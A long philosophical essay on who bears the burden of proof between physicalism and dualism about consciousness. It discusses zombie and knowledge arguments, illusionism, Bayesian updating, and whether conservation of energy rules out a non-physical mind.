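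This answers Gertler's general point about necessity, but dualists can say that the evidence about water was of a better kind. Gertler describes how chemists use the attraction between H₂O molecules, and the effect of temperature on their bonds, to explain why an ice cube keeps its shape in a glass while lukewarm water takes the shape of the glass. Someone who knew enough about the molecules could work out how ice behaves without ever seeing any, but nobody can work out from a description of neurons how a headache feels, or that it feels like anything.

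Kripke himself thought pain was different. When we seem to imagine water that isn't H₂O, we are really imagining some other liquid that looks and tastes like water. We can't explain away the thought of pain without C-fibres in the same way, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

Many physicalists answer that we have two ways of thinking about one brain process, and that we get one of them only by undergoing the process. This would explain why no amount of neuroscience seems to account for how an experience feels, without supposing that the experience and the brain process are two things. It may well be right, but it is a hypothesis about human concepts, and physicalists have to argue for it. The many physicalists who say that brain processes necessitate experience without being identical to it face another difficulty. They can't reply that an identity needs no explanation,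 because they don't claim that the two are identical.

### Who must show that zombies are impossible

The zombie argument uses this gap against materialism. *Describing zombies*, an online reply to another philosopher, sets out the version that David Chalmers calls his basic argument. Its premises are that our world contains conscious experiences and that there could have been a physically identical world in which the facts about experience were different, for example because nobody had any. The conclusion is that the facts about experience are something over and above the physical facts, so materialism is false.

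Most of the dispute is about the second step. Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), argues that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that something described is impossible. His example is a mile-high unicycle. None has ever existed, but the description seems to make sense, and it is hard to see what more anyone could do to show that such a thing is possible. Anyone who thinks it impossible has to say where the contradiction is, and can't just define unicycles as shorter than that.

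Chalmers says the same about zombies. He thinks that any physical replica of him would probably be conscious, and claims only that the idea of a zombie contains no contradiction. To support this, he borrows a case from Block in which the people of China each do the job of one neuron, signalling to one another by radio and together controlling a robot body. Many people doubt that this system would feel anything. Chalmers suspects that it would, but thinks their doubt makes sense. If so, he argues, it also makes sense to suppose that a system of real neurons feels nothing, because the idea of a neuron doesn't imply experience any more than the idea of a person with a radio does.

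This rule about the burden works best for simple cases. In discussing whether we can conceive of zombies, Cottrell agrees that anyone who thinks unicorns inconceivable must say why, since we can draw a horse with a horn. But he finds it much harder to say whether we can conceive of a person who behaves normally with only sawdust in their skull. We can say the words, but it is less clear that we have imagined how such a person could work.

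Chalmers himself mentions Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He says that people who think they can imagine a counterexample are really imagining mathematicians who announce one by mistake, and that enough reflection will expose this kind of error. But the theorem went unproven for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles completed his proof in 1994. In 1900 nobody could have pointed to a contradiction in the idea of a counterexample, although there was one. So our failure to find a contradiction in the idea of zombies is only modest evidence that there is none. Chalmers replies that we don't need to imagine every neuron, since the details could matter only through what they enable the brain to do, and that anyone who disagrees must explain how else they could matter.

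Even if zombies are conceivable, they may be impossible, just as it may be impossible for water not to be H₂O even though we can conceive of it. Chalmers's discussion of the burden of proof is about whether physical facts could explain experience. He thinks conceivability is enough to settle that question, because a full explanation would let us deduce experience from the physical facts. To conclude that physicalism is false, a dualist must also assume, as Gertler puts it, that there are no brute necessities, meaning necessary connections that we could never understand. The dualist needs this assumption, so the dualist should defend it. Gertler thinks it has some support, because we don't need brute necessities to explain anything else.

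The knowledge argument needs the same assumption. It holds that what Mary learns on first seeing red can't be a physical fact, because she already knew all the physical facts. Some physicalists say she only acquires a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Dennett denies that she learns anything. He says she would notice at once if someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, because she would already know exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her.

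Koksvik, who defends interactionism, sees a difficulty here for his own side. If experiences affect the brain, Mary could identify the experience of red by its causes and effects before leaving the room. There would still seem to be something she didn't know, but he is uncertain whether it would be enough for the argument.

### Dennett and Strawson on what needs no proof

We could easily do without experience if it were only a hypothesis to explain behaviour. Chalmers agrees that nothing in physics would lead anyone to suspect that experience exists, and that if each of us did not know it from our own case, we would be right to abandon it, as biologists abandoned the vital spirit. The case for keeping it therefore depends largely on how far we can trust that knowledge.

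Dennett thought we should not put much trust in the intuition that our experiences have special inner qualities, which philosophers call "qualia". In "Illusionism as the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness" (2016), he compared consciousness to stage magic. When a magician seems to saw a person in half, we look for a trick before we consider revising physics. Illusionists think the brain similarly misleads us into believing in qualia. Dennett held that researchers should develop this theory first and give it up only if it fails. In "Not Disillusioned" (2016), Frankish admits that the intuition is powerful, but thinks that, given the present state of neuroscience, the rational policy is not to trust it.

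In *The Consciousness Deniers*, a 2018 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, the philosopher Galen Strawson calls the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim ever made. In *A hundred years of consciousness*, he says we know with certainty that consciousness exists. His main argument is that an illusion of experience would itself be an experience. A magician can make it seem that a person has been cut in two when they have not, but if it seems to you that you are in agony, you are already having a very unpleasant experience.

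Dennett replied in *‘Magic, Illusions, and Zombies’*, an exchange with Strawson in the same magazine. He said he denied consciousness only in the sense Strawson insists on, and he called the idea that we are directly acquainted with qualia "a philosopher's illusion". Strawson had expected this answer, and thought that people who give it use the word "consciousness" for something that leaves out what he means by it.

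Strawson's argument seems decisive against anyone who says that nothing ever feels like anything. It is weaker against someone who says only that we misdescribe our experiences when we reflect on them, since people can be certain that they are in pain and still be wrong about what pain is. Illusionists need to explain why pain seems as it does without appealing to another experience, and it is hard to see how they could do this to Strawson's satisfaction.

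Strawson himself holds that experience is entirely physical. If he is right that experience is what we know best, every theory has to include it, but it does not follow that experience is something beyond the physical. Dennett's "default" is only the theory for researchers to work on first, and it may still turn out to be false.

### Promissory materialism

In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), the philosopher Karl Popper used the term "promissory materialism" for the view that brain research will one day let materialists explain the mind in physical terms, though they can't yet. He objected that this is a prophecy not based on a survey of what brain research has found so far. His co-author, the neurophysiologist John Eccles, later called promissory materialism a superstition. Opponents of materialism still use the phrase. Mind Matters (2025), a site run by the Discovery Institute, which promotes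 intelligent design, applies it to a writer who likens consciousness to a set of conjuring tricks.

Popper was right that a discovery nobody has made is not evidence. If a materialist answers the zombie argument by saying that neuroscientists will eventually find the flaw in it, the argument remains unanswered for now. But expecting a physical explanation can be reasonable if similar expectations have been met before, and physicalists think they have, for example with heat and life. Popper and Eccles also left a gap in their own theory, because they believed that the mind acts on the brain but could not explain how any better than Descartes could.

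### Whether dualists face a higher standard

Some dualists accept that they have a burden of proof and object only to how heavy it is. Koksvik writes that interactionists seem to need proof beyond reasonable doubt just to be taken seriously. He thinks the right standard is the balance of probabilities, on which interactionism has only to be more likely than its rivals. But he thinks dualists must still give some reason to believe that the mind will not also turn out to be physical, as the wind did. People once found the wind mysterious, an invisible force that moved branches, and it turned out to be moving air.

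The standard he proposes is fair, though it helps interactionists less than he suggests. In a civil court, a claimant only has to show that their story is probably true, but that still takes better evidence when the story is an unlikely one. If well-tested physics makes interactionism improbable to begin with, lowering the standard of proof does not change that.

Koksvik also proposes a test for when we may accept a claim without arguing for it. This is safe if very little depends on the claim, or if we are extremely confident it is true. Between these extremes, our confidence should be in proportion to how much depends on the claim. He calls this the proportionality constraint and applies it to causal closure.

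Koksvik thinks that anyone who accepts closure has in practice already decided against dualism. Epiphenomenalists can accept closure, but he finds their view incredible, since it implies that nobody ever bought chocolate because of how it tastes. That leaves interactionism as the only plausible form of dualism, and closure rules it out. Yet of the philosophers Koksvik quotes in support of closure, only Papineau gives much of an argument for it. Koksvik also argues that neither the conservation of energy nor inductions from the history of science give closure the very strong support it would need.

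This is a sensible rule about what people may take for granted in an argument, but it is no reason to think closure less likely, because a claim doesn't become less probable when someone notices that it has important consequences. The rule also applies to dualists. The principle that there are no brute necessities decides as much as closure does, and dualists can't claim to be extremely confident of it either.

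Deviatko (2025), in *Mind-Body Dualism and Asymmetry of Standards of Evidence*, agrees that philosophers demand more of dualists than of physicalists, but does not think this is necessarily a mistake. In his view, standards of evidence should vary with the consequences and risks of being wrong, and adding something non-physical to the world is a major commitment. He also accepts that dualism is an extraordinary claim in Sagan's sense, because the success of science outweighs how obvious experience seems. He objects that the higher standard depends on metaphysical assumptions that physicalists seldom defend with the care they expect from dualists.

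Deviatko's main example is Frank Jackson's rejection of his own knowledge argument, which he had based on the thought experiment about Mary. The philosopher Howard Robinson reconstructs Jackson's reasoning. If the knowledge argument is sound and closure is true, the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects. But it is not credible that they have none, so either the argument is unsound or closure is false. Since the success of science obliges us to believe in closure, the argument must be unsound. Robinson objects that this reasoning doesn't identify what is wrong with the argument. Deviatko adds that dualists had to produce a detailed argument for their conclusion, while Jackson could simply assume closure.

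Deviatko overrates the knowledge argument when he says that it meets Sagan's standard. A thought experiment that its inventor came to reject is not extraordinary evidence. The form of Jackson's reply is also legitimate. The ancient philosopher Zeno gave clever arguments that nothing moves, and people were right to reject his conclusion long before anyone could find his mistake, because they had much better evidence that things do move.

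But a dualist can reverse this reasoning. Someone who is convinced by the case of Mary and finds it incredible that feelings have no effects can conclude that closure is false. Both arguments are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether we have better evidence for closure than for the claim that Mary learns a new fact. Jackson thought the success of science settled this. Deviatko replies that scientists have often succeeded without reducing anything to physics, and that when electromagnetism did not fit the physics of its day, they added new basic concepts to physics.

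## The case that neither side starts with the burden

In George Berkeley's *Three Dialogues* (1713), the character Hylas runs out of arguments for the existence of matter but says he will keep believing in it until someone gives him good reasons to stop. His opponent Philonous, who thinks that only minds and their ideas exist, replies that the proof should come from whoever makes the positive claim. Dare and Kingsbury (2008) use this exchange in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* to illustrate what they consider a widespread mistake. Hylas and Philonous disagree about who has the burden of proof, but both assume that one of them must have it.

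Philosophers sometimes call this sort of exchange "burden tennis", a phrase usually credited to Daniel Dennett. Dennett took part in it himself in his 1988 essay *Quining Qualia*, where he wrote, "I want to shift the burden of proof", and asked anyone who appeals to private, subjective properties to prove first that they are not making a mistake. Strawson in effect shifts the burden back when he says we know with certainty that we are conscious.

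### Where unequal burdens make sense

Dare and Kingsbury think it is legitimate to give one side a heavier burden only if that serves the purpose of the discussion. In a formal debate, for example, a false claim stands unless the other team spots the error. This would be an absurd rule for finding out the truth, but it is a good way to compare the teams' skill.

Courts care more about the truth than debaters do, but they also protect people's rights. In New Zealand, police found marijuana in the pocket of a campaigner called Chris Fowlie, and the judge dismissed the charge because the search had been unreasonable. Someone who only wanted to know whether Fowlie had marijuana would have accepted what the police found as evidence.

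Safety is another good reason for an unequal burden. A handyman who doesn't know whether a borrowed ladder is safe should stay off it, because a fall is much worse than a blocked gutter. He has to act as if the ladder were unsafe, but he has no reason to believe that it is.

Dare and Kingsbury think that putting a heavier burden of proof on one side usually hinders an inquiry whose only aim is to find out what is true. Their example is the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors blamed excess acid. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported a link with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in 1983, the Australian Gastroenterology Society turned down Marshall's report for its annual meeting, one of only eight rejected out of 67 submissions. Marshall and Warren ran a controlled trial of antibiotics in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse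 the treatment until 1994.

Dare and Kingsbury mention a partial defence of the doctors. Acid-suppressing drugs healed about 95 percent of ulcers within weeks and were very safe, while the early antibiotics had unpleasant side effects. That gave doctors a reason to keep prescribing the old drugs for a while, but not to doubt that bacteria caused the ulcers.

Dare and Kingsbury argue that new and established theories have to meet the same standard. People with new theories have more left to do because supporters of an established theory have already done most of the work and can point to the results. If this is right, Papineau doesn't need a presumption in favour of causal closure, because he can cite a century of physiology, and his case is as good as that physiology. Dare and Kingsbury add that a consensus is not itself evidence. This goes a little too far, since an outsider who can't assess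 the experiments learns something from the experts' agreement. But treating the experiments and the agreement as separate reasons would count the same evidence twice.

They allow some exceptions even where truth is the aim. Taxpayers, for example, have to prove their income because they have the records. Neither side in the dispute about consciousness has better access to the evidence in this way, since physicalists and dualists read the same journals and each can examine only their own mind from the inside.

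*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) argues that Dare and Kingsbury are right about one kind of burden and wrong about another. It distinguishes the burden of having evidence for a belief from the burden of presenting it. When truth is the only aim, everyone needs evidence to the same standard, because evidence that makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount. But it is often efficient for one side to present its evidence first. If someone announces that they have achieved cold fusion, we can reasonably wait to hear their evidence before trying to refute them.

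Interactionists should be the first to show a non-physical cause at work, because nobody can check every neuron for an effect that no one has described. But that doesn't entitle physicalists to believe in causal closure without evidence of their own.

The distinction also applies to zombies. Aijaz and colleagues quote Lycan's rule that anyone who says something is impossible must give an argument, unless it is obviously impossible. Chalmers relies on much the same rule. The rule is reasonable if it means only that physicalists should explain what is wrong with the idea of a zombie, but it is much harder to accept if it means that everyone else may believe zombies are possible without any evidence.

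### Weighing evidence without a threshold

A jury has to decide whether the evidence passes a certain point, because it must either convict or acquit. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that people in a discussion often only want to become more or less confident of a claim. They can go from 60 to 70 percent confident without asking whether anyone has proved it.

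Bayes's theorem says how far a finding should move them:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × Bayes factor

A finding's Bayes factor for physicalism is its probability if physicalism is true, divided by its probability if physicalism is false. For example, a finding that is 50 percent likely if physicalism is true and 10 percent likely if it is false has a Bayes factor of 5.

Anna and Ben both hear of this finding. Anna already thinks the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of physicalism, and she ends at 495 to 1, a rise from 99% to 99.8%. Ben thinks physicalism is probably false, so he starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 5 to 4, a rise from 20% to about 56%. Ben has changed sides and Anna has hardly moved, but they have given the finding the same weight, and neither had to ask who had the burden of proof. Three more findings of the same strength, each independent of the others, would take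 Ben to 625 to 4, or about 156 to 1, making him more confident than Anna was at the start.

Physicalists and most dualists both expect a perfect correlation between a pattern of brain activity and pain. If each view made that finding 90 percent likely, the Bayes factor would be 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1. Anna's odds would stay at 99 to 1 and Ben's at 1 to 4, even after a thousand more correlations of this kind.

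A view can also fit a finding without having predicted it, as Lycan's dualism fits the effects of brain damage. If this dualism would have fitted equally well with a brain that only relayed sensations, it divided the probability between that outcome and the one observed, so the Bayes factor favours physicalism.

"Physicalism is false" covers several views, which complicates the calculation. Suppose someone gives physicalism, epiphenomenalism and interactionism odds of 2 to 1 to 1, and a search of the brain then finds no departure from physical law. This result was certain if physicalism or epiphenomenalism is true. If interactionism is true, it had a one in five chance, because the effect might have been too small to detect. The odds become 10 to 5 to 1. Physicalism has risen from 50 to about 63 percent, but only because interactionism has become less likely. It is still twice as likely as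 epiphenomenalism, as it was before the search.

### Schwitzgebel on bizarre theories

Some philosophers, such as Colin McGinn and Noam Chomsky, think we will probably never know how the brain produces experience, but are certain that the process is natural. In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, Schwitzgebel (2013) asks how they can rule out souls if they know so little. He thinks some "crazy" view of the mind must be true, meaning one that most people without special training are confident is false and that the evidence doesn't compel us to believe.

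Schwitzgebel argues that materialism becomes bizarre once its supporters say exactly which things can feel pain. If feeling pain requires a brain like ours, then aliens that run on hydraulics feel no pain, even if they scream when injured and write novels about their agony. If it requires only states that play the same causal role as pain, then a suitable arrangement of beer cans, wire and windmills could be in agony. He thinks that every developed form of dualism, idealism or compromise is bizarre too, with epiphenomenalism as an easy example.

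Philosophers have been building theories of what exists for more than two thousand years, and he can't find one that respects common sense throughout. He concludes that this is probably because common sense contradicts itself about these matters, so any consistent theory has to violate part of it.

That would not matter if the evidence for one theory were overwhelming, as it is for relativity, which is also bizarre. Schwitzgebel thinks no theory of the mind has such evidence, because well-informed people disagree, nobody has a reliable method for settling the dispute, and the theories depend on doubtful claims about the universe as a whole. We can be sure that one of several theories is true without being justified in believing any particular one, as he thinks may be the case with interpretations of quantum mechanics.

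This is a good argument against certainty, but it doesn't make the theories equally probable. Someone who is 60 percent confident of physicalism, and divides the rest among its rivals, can agree with Schwitzgebel that the evidence compels no one. Melnyk, who would accept a hypothesis if it is more probable than each rival, could call this person a physicalist.

Schwitzgebel also has a presumption in favor of common sense, since he says we should depart from it only when we have enough reason. Every theory therefore has a burden, which differs from saying that none has. And if common sense contradicts itself about the mind, it is unclear why conflict with it should count for much against a theory.

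### The symmetry argument

Balog reaches a similar stalemate in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem* by comparing the arguments on each side. If the zombie argument works, it shows without any observation that nothing purely physical could be conscious. So a physicalist doesn't have to find a contradiction in the idea of a zombie, and can just argue that we can't rule out a purely physical mind without observation. If we can't, one of the zombie argument's premises must be false, and Balog thinks it is the step from what we can conceive to what is possible.

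Physicalists can support this reply with the idea that we have two ways of thinking about one brain process, so zombies seem possible whether or not they are. Dualists will object that this takes for granted that the experience is physical, which is the point in dispute. Physicalists can likewise object that dualists take for granted that whatever we can clearly conceive is possible. According to Balog, each side can defend itself and regard the other as begging the question, and neither reasoning nor observation can decide between them. She suggests that both views are true, because they describe one reality in two sets of concepts that differ even about what a property or a law is.

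Her stalemate is only between physicalism and a dualism that accepts causal closure and holds that experiences overdetermine their effects. She sets epiphenomenalism aside as too implausible. She agrees that evidence could in principle confirm interactionism, but thinks that none has been found and that the prospects are poor. Lycan defends the consistency of the overdetermination view but calls it silly. The dualism most people would recognise, on which feelings make a difference to what the body does, can still be tested.

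Even within those limits, two views need not be equally likely just because the arguments for them are equally strong. If simplicity is a sign of truth, it could favour physicalism. Someone who shares Gertler's doubts that simplicity is a sign of truth has no obvious way to decide between the two views.

### Where the starting odds come from

Anna and Ben agreed about the finding, but the calculation doesn't determine which priors they should have started with, and a burden of proof that we reject can easily return through a prior. To make Anna think physicalism more likely false than true, a dualist needs evidence with a Bayes factor of more than 99 against it. To make Ben think it more likely true than false, a physicalist needs a factor of only a little more than 4 in its favor. In effect, Anna gives the dualist a burden about 25 times as heavy as the one Ben gives the physicalist.

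In *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) think priors should come from shared background knowledge, and in practice from the agreement of the relevant experts. If priors were a matter of taste, someone who already believes in alien visitors could treat every unexplained light in the sky as probably a spaceship, and no one could object. Astronomers agree that visits from other stars are extremely improbable, so people who report them have the burden of proof.

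Deferring to experts works for flying saucers because astronomers know a lot about interstellar distances. It helps less with consciousness, because only about half of philosophers favour physicalism and it isn't clear who else the experts would be. Physicists can say how improbable a new force is, which bears on interactionism, but they have no special expertise on whether experience is something more than the brain processes that accompany it.

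Pigliucci and Boudry also reject Philonous's rule that the burden falls on the positive claim, because almost any claim can be worded as a positive or a negative. "Everything is physical" means the same as "nothing non-physical exists", though the first sounds positive and the second negative. Historians make the positive claim that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the camps, but the burden is on anyone who denies it, because historians have already provided the evidence.

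So Anna has to defend her 99 to 1, and Ben his 1 to 4. Anna might point to how often scientists have found physical explanations, though how much this supports her odds depends on which past puzzles consciousness resembles. She then can't cite the same successes again as new evidence. Ben might say that physicalism leaves out what pain is like, but then he can't present the case of Mary as a further reason if it relies on the same intuition. Physicalists and dualists can both easily count the same reason twice, because few of them state their starting odds or which reasons they have already counted.

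Expecting exact odds here is unrealistic. Someone may be able to say only that the odds are between 2 to 1 and 50 to 1. A Bayes factor of 5 still raises that range to between 10 to 1 and 250 to 1, and a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged.

### A default for research and a default for belief

Researchers can't suspend judgement about everything, because they have to decide what to do next. In 1941 the psychologist Karl Lashley described the blind patch with a shimmering edge that drifted across his vision before his migraines. He timed it and inferred that something was moving over his visual cortex at about three millimetres a minute. A few years later the physiologist Aristides Leão found a wave of about that speed in the brains of rabbits. Lashley made progress because he looked for a physical cause. But an epiphenomenalist, or an interactionist who thought that the mind acts elsewhere in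 the brain, could have done the same study.

A working assumption needs less support than a belief. Aijaz and colleagues note that we can reasonably set a lower standard for deciding that a hypothesis is worth exploring than for deciding that it is true. An oil company, for example, may drill at a site without believing there is oil there, if it thinks the chance is one in four and no other site looks better.

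Physicalism is a good default of this kind. Researchers who assume it look for mechanisms, which they know how to do, whereas "a non-physical mind did it" suggests few experiments unless someone says what the mind does and when. Most laboratories therefore have a reason to assume physicalism even if its probability is well below one half. A few researchers can still work on the alternatives, as Marshall and Warren did with ulcers.

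A default is harder to justify for belief than for research. Lycan remains a materialist while admitting that his belief is not in proportion to the evidence. His materialism would need no defense if it only guided his choice of what to work on, but as a belief it is hard to reconcile with the view that inquiry consists of weighing evidence. The same would be true of a dualist's refusal to give up the soul until someone disproves it. Deviatko's complaint about unequal standards is strongest where philosophers go from using an assumption because it is useful to believing it.

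The working assumption can also affect the evidence. A physiologist who assumes that nothing non-physical acts on neurons will probably attribute an odd reading to faulty equipment, and will usually be right. But a laboratory that discarded every such reading would report no sign of a mental force whether or not there was one, so its report would be evidence for neither side (a Bayes factor of 1).

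## Whether conservation of energy rules out a non-physical mind

Many philosophers think that nobody needs to search the brain for a mental force, because the conservation of energy already rules one out. Their argument is short:

1. If a non-physical mind moves matter, the amount of energy in the physical world changes.
2. The amount of energy in the physical world never changes.
3. So no non-physical mind moves matter.

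In *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, Pitts (2019) calls the argument from conservation of energy against a non-physical mind "brain-free", because people can make it without knowing anything about brains. Daniel Dennett gave a well-known version in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He wrote that dualism seems to violate the principle that rules out perpetual motion machines, and that many people regard this as "the inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism".

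The argument from conservation of energy applies only to interactionism, since epiphenomenalists accept its conclusion that nothing non-physical acts on the brain. If the argument works, interactionists have a burden of proof they could never meet. Otherwise, physicalists need other evidence for that conclusion.

### From Leibniz to Dennett

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published the first version of the conservation argument in the 1690s. Descartes had thought that the total quantity of motion, roughly size multiplied by speed regardless of direction, stays the same. That seemed to leave room for a soul to steer particles in the brain without adding any motion. Leibniz pointed out that the conserved quantity is momentum, mass multiplied by velocity, which depends on direction. If a one-kilogram ball rolling east at two metres per second turns north without slowing down, it loses all its eastward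 momentum, and some other body has to gain it. If a soul turned the ball, no other body would gain that momentum, so the total would change.

Leibniz also believed in the conservation of "living force", mass multiplied by the square of speed, which is a precursor of the modern concept of energy. He concluded that the soul could not act on the body without "a complete derangement of the laws of Nature". He still believed in souls, but thought God had arranged body and soul to run in step, so that a person feels pain when they stub a toe even though the toe does not cause the pain.

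In *Conservation of Energy* (2020), Pitts notes that Descartes may never have meant his law to cover bodies with souls. Isaac Newton wrote in an unpublished draft that animals move their bodies by the power of will, and he did not believe that living force is conserved, because colliding bodies often lose some of it. Leonhard Euler, the leading physicist of the mid-eighteenth century, firmly believed that the soul acts on the body. Pitts infers that neither Newton nor Euler minded if momentum was not conserved in a living person, though he knows of no passage in which either of them answers Leibniz.

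The argument became much stronger in the nineteenth century. James Joule used a paddle wheel turning in water to measure how much heat a given amount of motion produces, which showed that motion lost to friction becomes heat. Hermann von Helmholtz extended the conservation of energy to living things, and people began to use Leibniz's argument against the soul itself. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell and others noticed a possible reply. Someone who fires a gun supplies very little of the energy that moves the bullet, and a mind might control the body in the same way, by adding only a tiny amount of energy.

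The philosopher Mario Bunge wrote in 1980 that if an immaterial mind could create energy, then physics, chemistry, biology and even economics would collapse. Whether he was right depends on what the conservation law requires.

### Local and conditional conservation

At school most people learn that the total amount of energy is constant. Physicists now use a stronger law, which applies separately at every place:

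∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0

Here ρ is the density of energy at a place, and ∂ρ/∂t is how fast it is rising. J describes the flow of energy, and ∇·J is how much more energy flows out of the place than in. The equation means that the energy in any region changes only by the amount that crosses its boundary. *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (Cucu and Pitts, 2019) compares energy to people in a room. If we ignore births and deaths, the number of people changes only when someone enters or leaves through a door.

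The equation doesn't include the total energy of the universe. Cosmologists doubt that this total is well defined, because adding up the energy everywhere may give an infinite answer. The argument's second premise is therefore doubtful as stated, but this doesn't help the interactionist much, because the premise can be restated for brains, as Cucu and Pitts do. A brain's energy is always changing, since it takes in energy from the blood and gives off heat, but the law still requires every change to equal the net energy passing through the brain's surface.

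The law is also conditional. Physicists can describe a system by a single quantity L, called its Lagrangian, which in simple cases is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The equations for how the system moves follow from L, and so does the rate at which its energy E changes:

dE/dt = −∂L/∂t

The right-hand side is zero unless L depends on time directly, rather than only through the particles' motion. So energy stays constant if the laws governing the system, including the effects of anything outside it, are the same at all times. Joseph-Louis Lagrange knew a version of this result by 1811.

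In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of the laws of physics comes with a conservation law. A symmetry here is a change that makes no difference to the laws, such as moving everything a metre to the left or starting an hour later, and it is continuous if the change can be as small as we like. Energy is conserved if the laws are the same at all times, and momentum is conserved if they are the same in all places.

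Noether also proved the less well-known converse, that if a conservation law holds, so does the matching symmetry. Therefore, if the laws of physics vary over time, energy conservation fails, and if they vary from place to place, momentum conservation fails.

### One particle and an outside push

Suppose a ball with a mass of one kilogram drifts through empty space in a straight line at two metres per second. For one second, something that is not part of the physical world pushes it forward. The push F(t) rises smoothly from zero and falls back to zero, with an average of one newton. If v is the ball's speed and x its position along the line, the Lagrangian is:

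L = ½mv² + F(t)x

The one-kilogram ball speeds up from two to three metres per second. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², rises from 2 to 4.5 joules, a gain of 2.5 joules with no physical source. Its momentum also rises, from 2 to 3 kilogram-metres per second.

The rule for dE/dt shows when the energy appears. With this Lagrangian, the energy is ½mv² − F(t)x, and its rate of change is:

dE/dt = −x dF/dt

Before the push, F is zero and isn't changing, so the energy stays at 2 joules. Afterwards F is zero again and the energy stays at 4.5 joules. Conservation of energy fails only during the push.

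If another ball had done the pushing, total energy would have been conserved. The second ball, together with the force between the two, would have lost 2.5 joules, and a Lagrangian for both balls would not have depended on time. But an immaterial mind is usually assumed to have no energy to lose. Pitts gives the similar example of a particle falling in a gravitational field whose strength someone varies from outside. He thinks dualists should picture the soul's influence in the same way, as something that appears in the equations for matter but changes in a way no physical equation governs.

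For matter spread through space, engineers have a version of the local law that allows for outside influences:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = source

The source is zero wherever nothing outside is acting, so the ordinary law holds exactly there. If a mind added a little energy to some neurons, energy would still be conserved in refrigerators and stars. Pitts calls this "gentle failure", and it completely answers Bunge's objection. Physicists and engineers often study systems under an outside influence, but in those cases they could always account for the missing energy by including more of the surroundings.

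### Whether the argument begs the question

Pitts accepts the first premise, which many dualists have tried to deny. If a woman's soul raises her arm, it acts on her brain at a particular moment. Because its influence varies with time and place, the converse of Noether's theorem implies that neither energy nor momentum is conserved where it acts.

He rejects the second premise, at least when it isn't supported by evidence from brains. Saying that energy and momentum balance exactly in every brain at every moment is almost the same as saying that no non-physical mind acts there, so anyone who starts from this premise has assumed what the interactionist denies. Mohrhoff (1997) had made a related argument in *Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws*, that the conservation law is either true by definition, in which case no mind could threaten it, or true only if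 the physical world is causally closed.

Physicists have repeatedly confirmed the conservation of energy, but Pitts argues that evidence from steam engines and refrigerators would be relevant only if someone had thought that souls act on them. An interactionist is as confident as a physicalist that the energy in a refrigerator will balance, so the Bayes factor is 1. Pitts makes the same point about digestion and muscles, since Descartes regarded the body as a machine and would have expected ordinary physics to hold in the stomach and the elbow.

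Conservation of energy doesn't seem to refute interactionism by itself, but Pitts gives too little weight to evidence from outside the brain. A law that has held in every kind of matter anyone has tested will probably hold in the next kind too, and brains contain the same sorts of atoms as everything else. This is a reason to give interactionism lower odds from the start, even if confirming the law in yet another refrigerator doesn't change them.

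Cucu and Pitts partly concede this. They say that if dualists had no arguments, refusing to extend the law to brains would be unreasonable, like making an exception for Venus. So the strength of the case from conservation depends on how good the arguments for dualism are. The best-known ones, about Mary and zombies, support epiphenomenalism as much as interactionism, and an epiphenomenalist expects energy to balance in the brain. To have a reason to expect an exception, a dualist must also claim that feelings affect what people do. Most people find this obvious, but it is a separate claim, and physicalists accept it too.

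Pitts thinks that a good objection to interactionism would have to come from neuroscience, and that most experts say neuroscientists have one. They would not need to measure energy to make it. The formula for energy density depends on which theory we use, and nobody could work out its value throughout a brain. It is easier to check whether the parts of a neuron move as the physical equations predict. If they do, interactionists have a serious problem even without an appeal to energy conservation. The conservation law then adds little to Papineau's argument from physiology, which was about the same evidence.

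### Forces from outside physics

Edward Averill and B. F. Keating defended interactionism in 1981 by pointing out that the conservation laws apply to systems on which no external force acts. If the mind exerts such a force on the brain, the laws don't require the brain's energy or momentum to stay the same, so the mind breaks no law by changing them. Pitts gives essentially the same answer and calls their paper the best earlier work he knows of, though they discuss neither the converse of Noether's theorem nor the fact that conservation is local.

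Koksvik has an argument that counts against this reply. In a 2007 article quoted in White's *Conservation Laws and Interactionist Dualism* (2017), he says that all the experiments supporting energy conservation were done on entirely physical systems. He concludes that they support a law about physical things alone, which is that their total energy stays constant. Averill and Keating can't get round that law by calling the mind an external force, because any energy the mind added would break it. Koksvik still thinks interactionists can survive the objection, and he argues in his thesis that there are other useful and well-supported versions of the law that do not exclude their view.

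White replies that nobody has tested the law about physical things where it is most likely to fail, in a brain when a mental event occurs. This is a fair reply, but it leaves interactionism with an untested possibility and no evidence. Averill and Keating offer no evidence either. They show that a mental force would be consistent with the laws as physicists state them, but someone still has to find one.

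White has a different objection to Averill and Keating, who hold that the mind exerts a force but has no energy. He finds it hard to see how anything without energy could exert a force. The mathematics supports them here. In the example of the ball, F(t) changes the motion without having any energy of its own, because the Lagrangian contains no term for how F itself develops. People may still find it incredible that something without energy could push a ball, but that is Princess Elisabeth's objection, which doesn't depend on the conservation of energy.

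### Attempts to keep the energy balanced

Other dualists have tried to show that the mind could act on the brain without changing the total amount of energy. Broad, for instance, suggested that the mind only redistributes energy, such as by deciding when some chemical energy turns into movement.

White points out that the mind could hardly alter when or where energy changes form without altering how some particles move. Unless other particles recoil, this changes the total momentum, and Broad's proposal needs an outside force after all. Pitts adds that the proposal also fails to conserve energy. The mind would still act at some times and not at others, and by the converse theorem this is enough to break the conservation of energy in any system that a Lagrangian describes.

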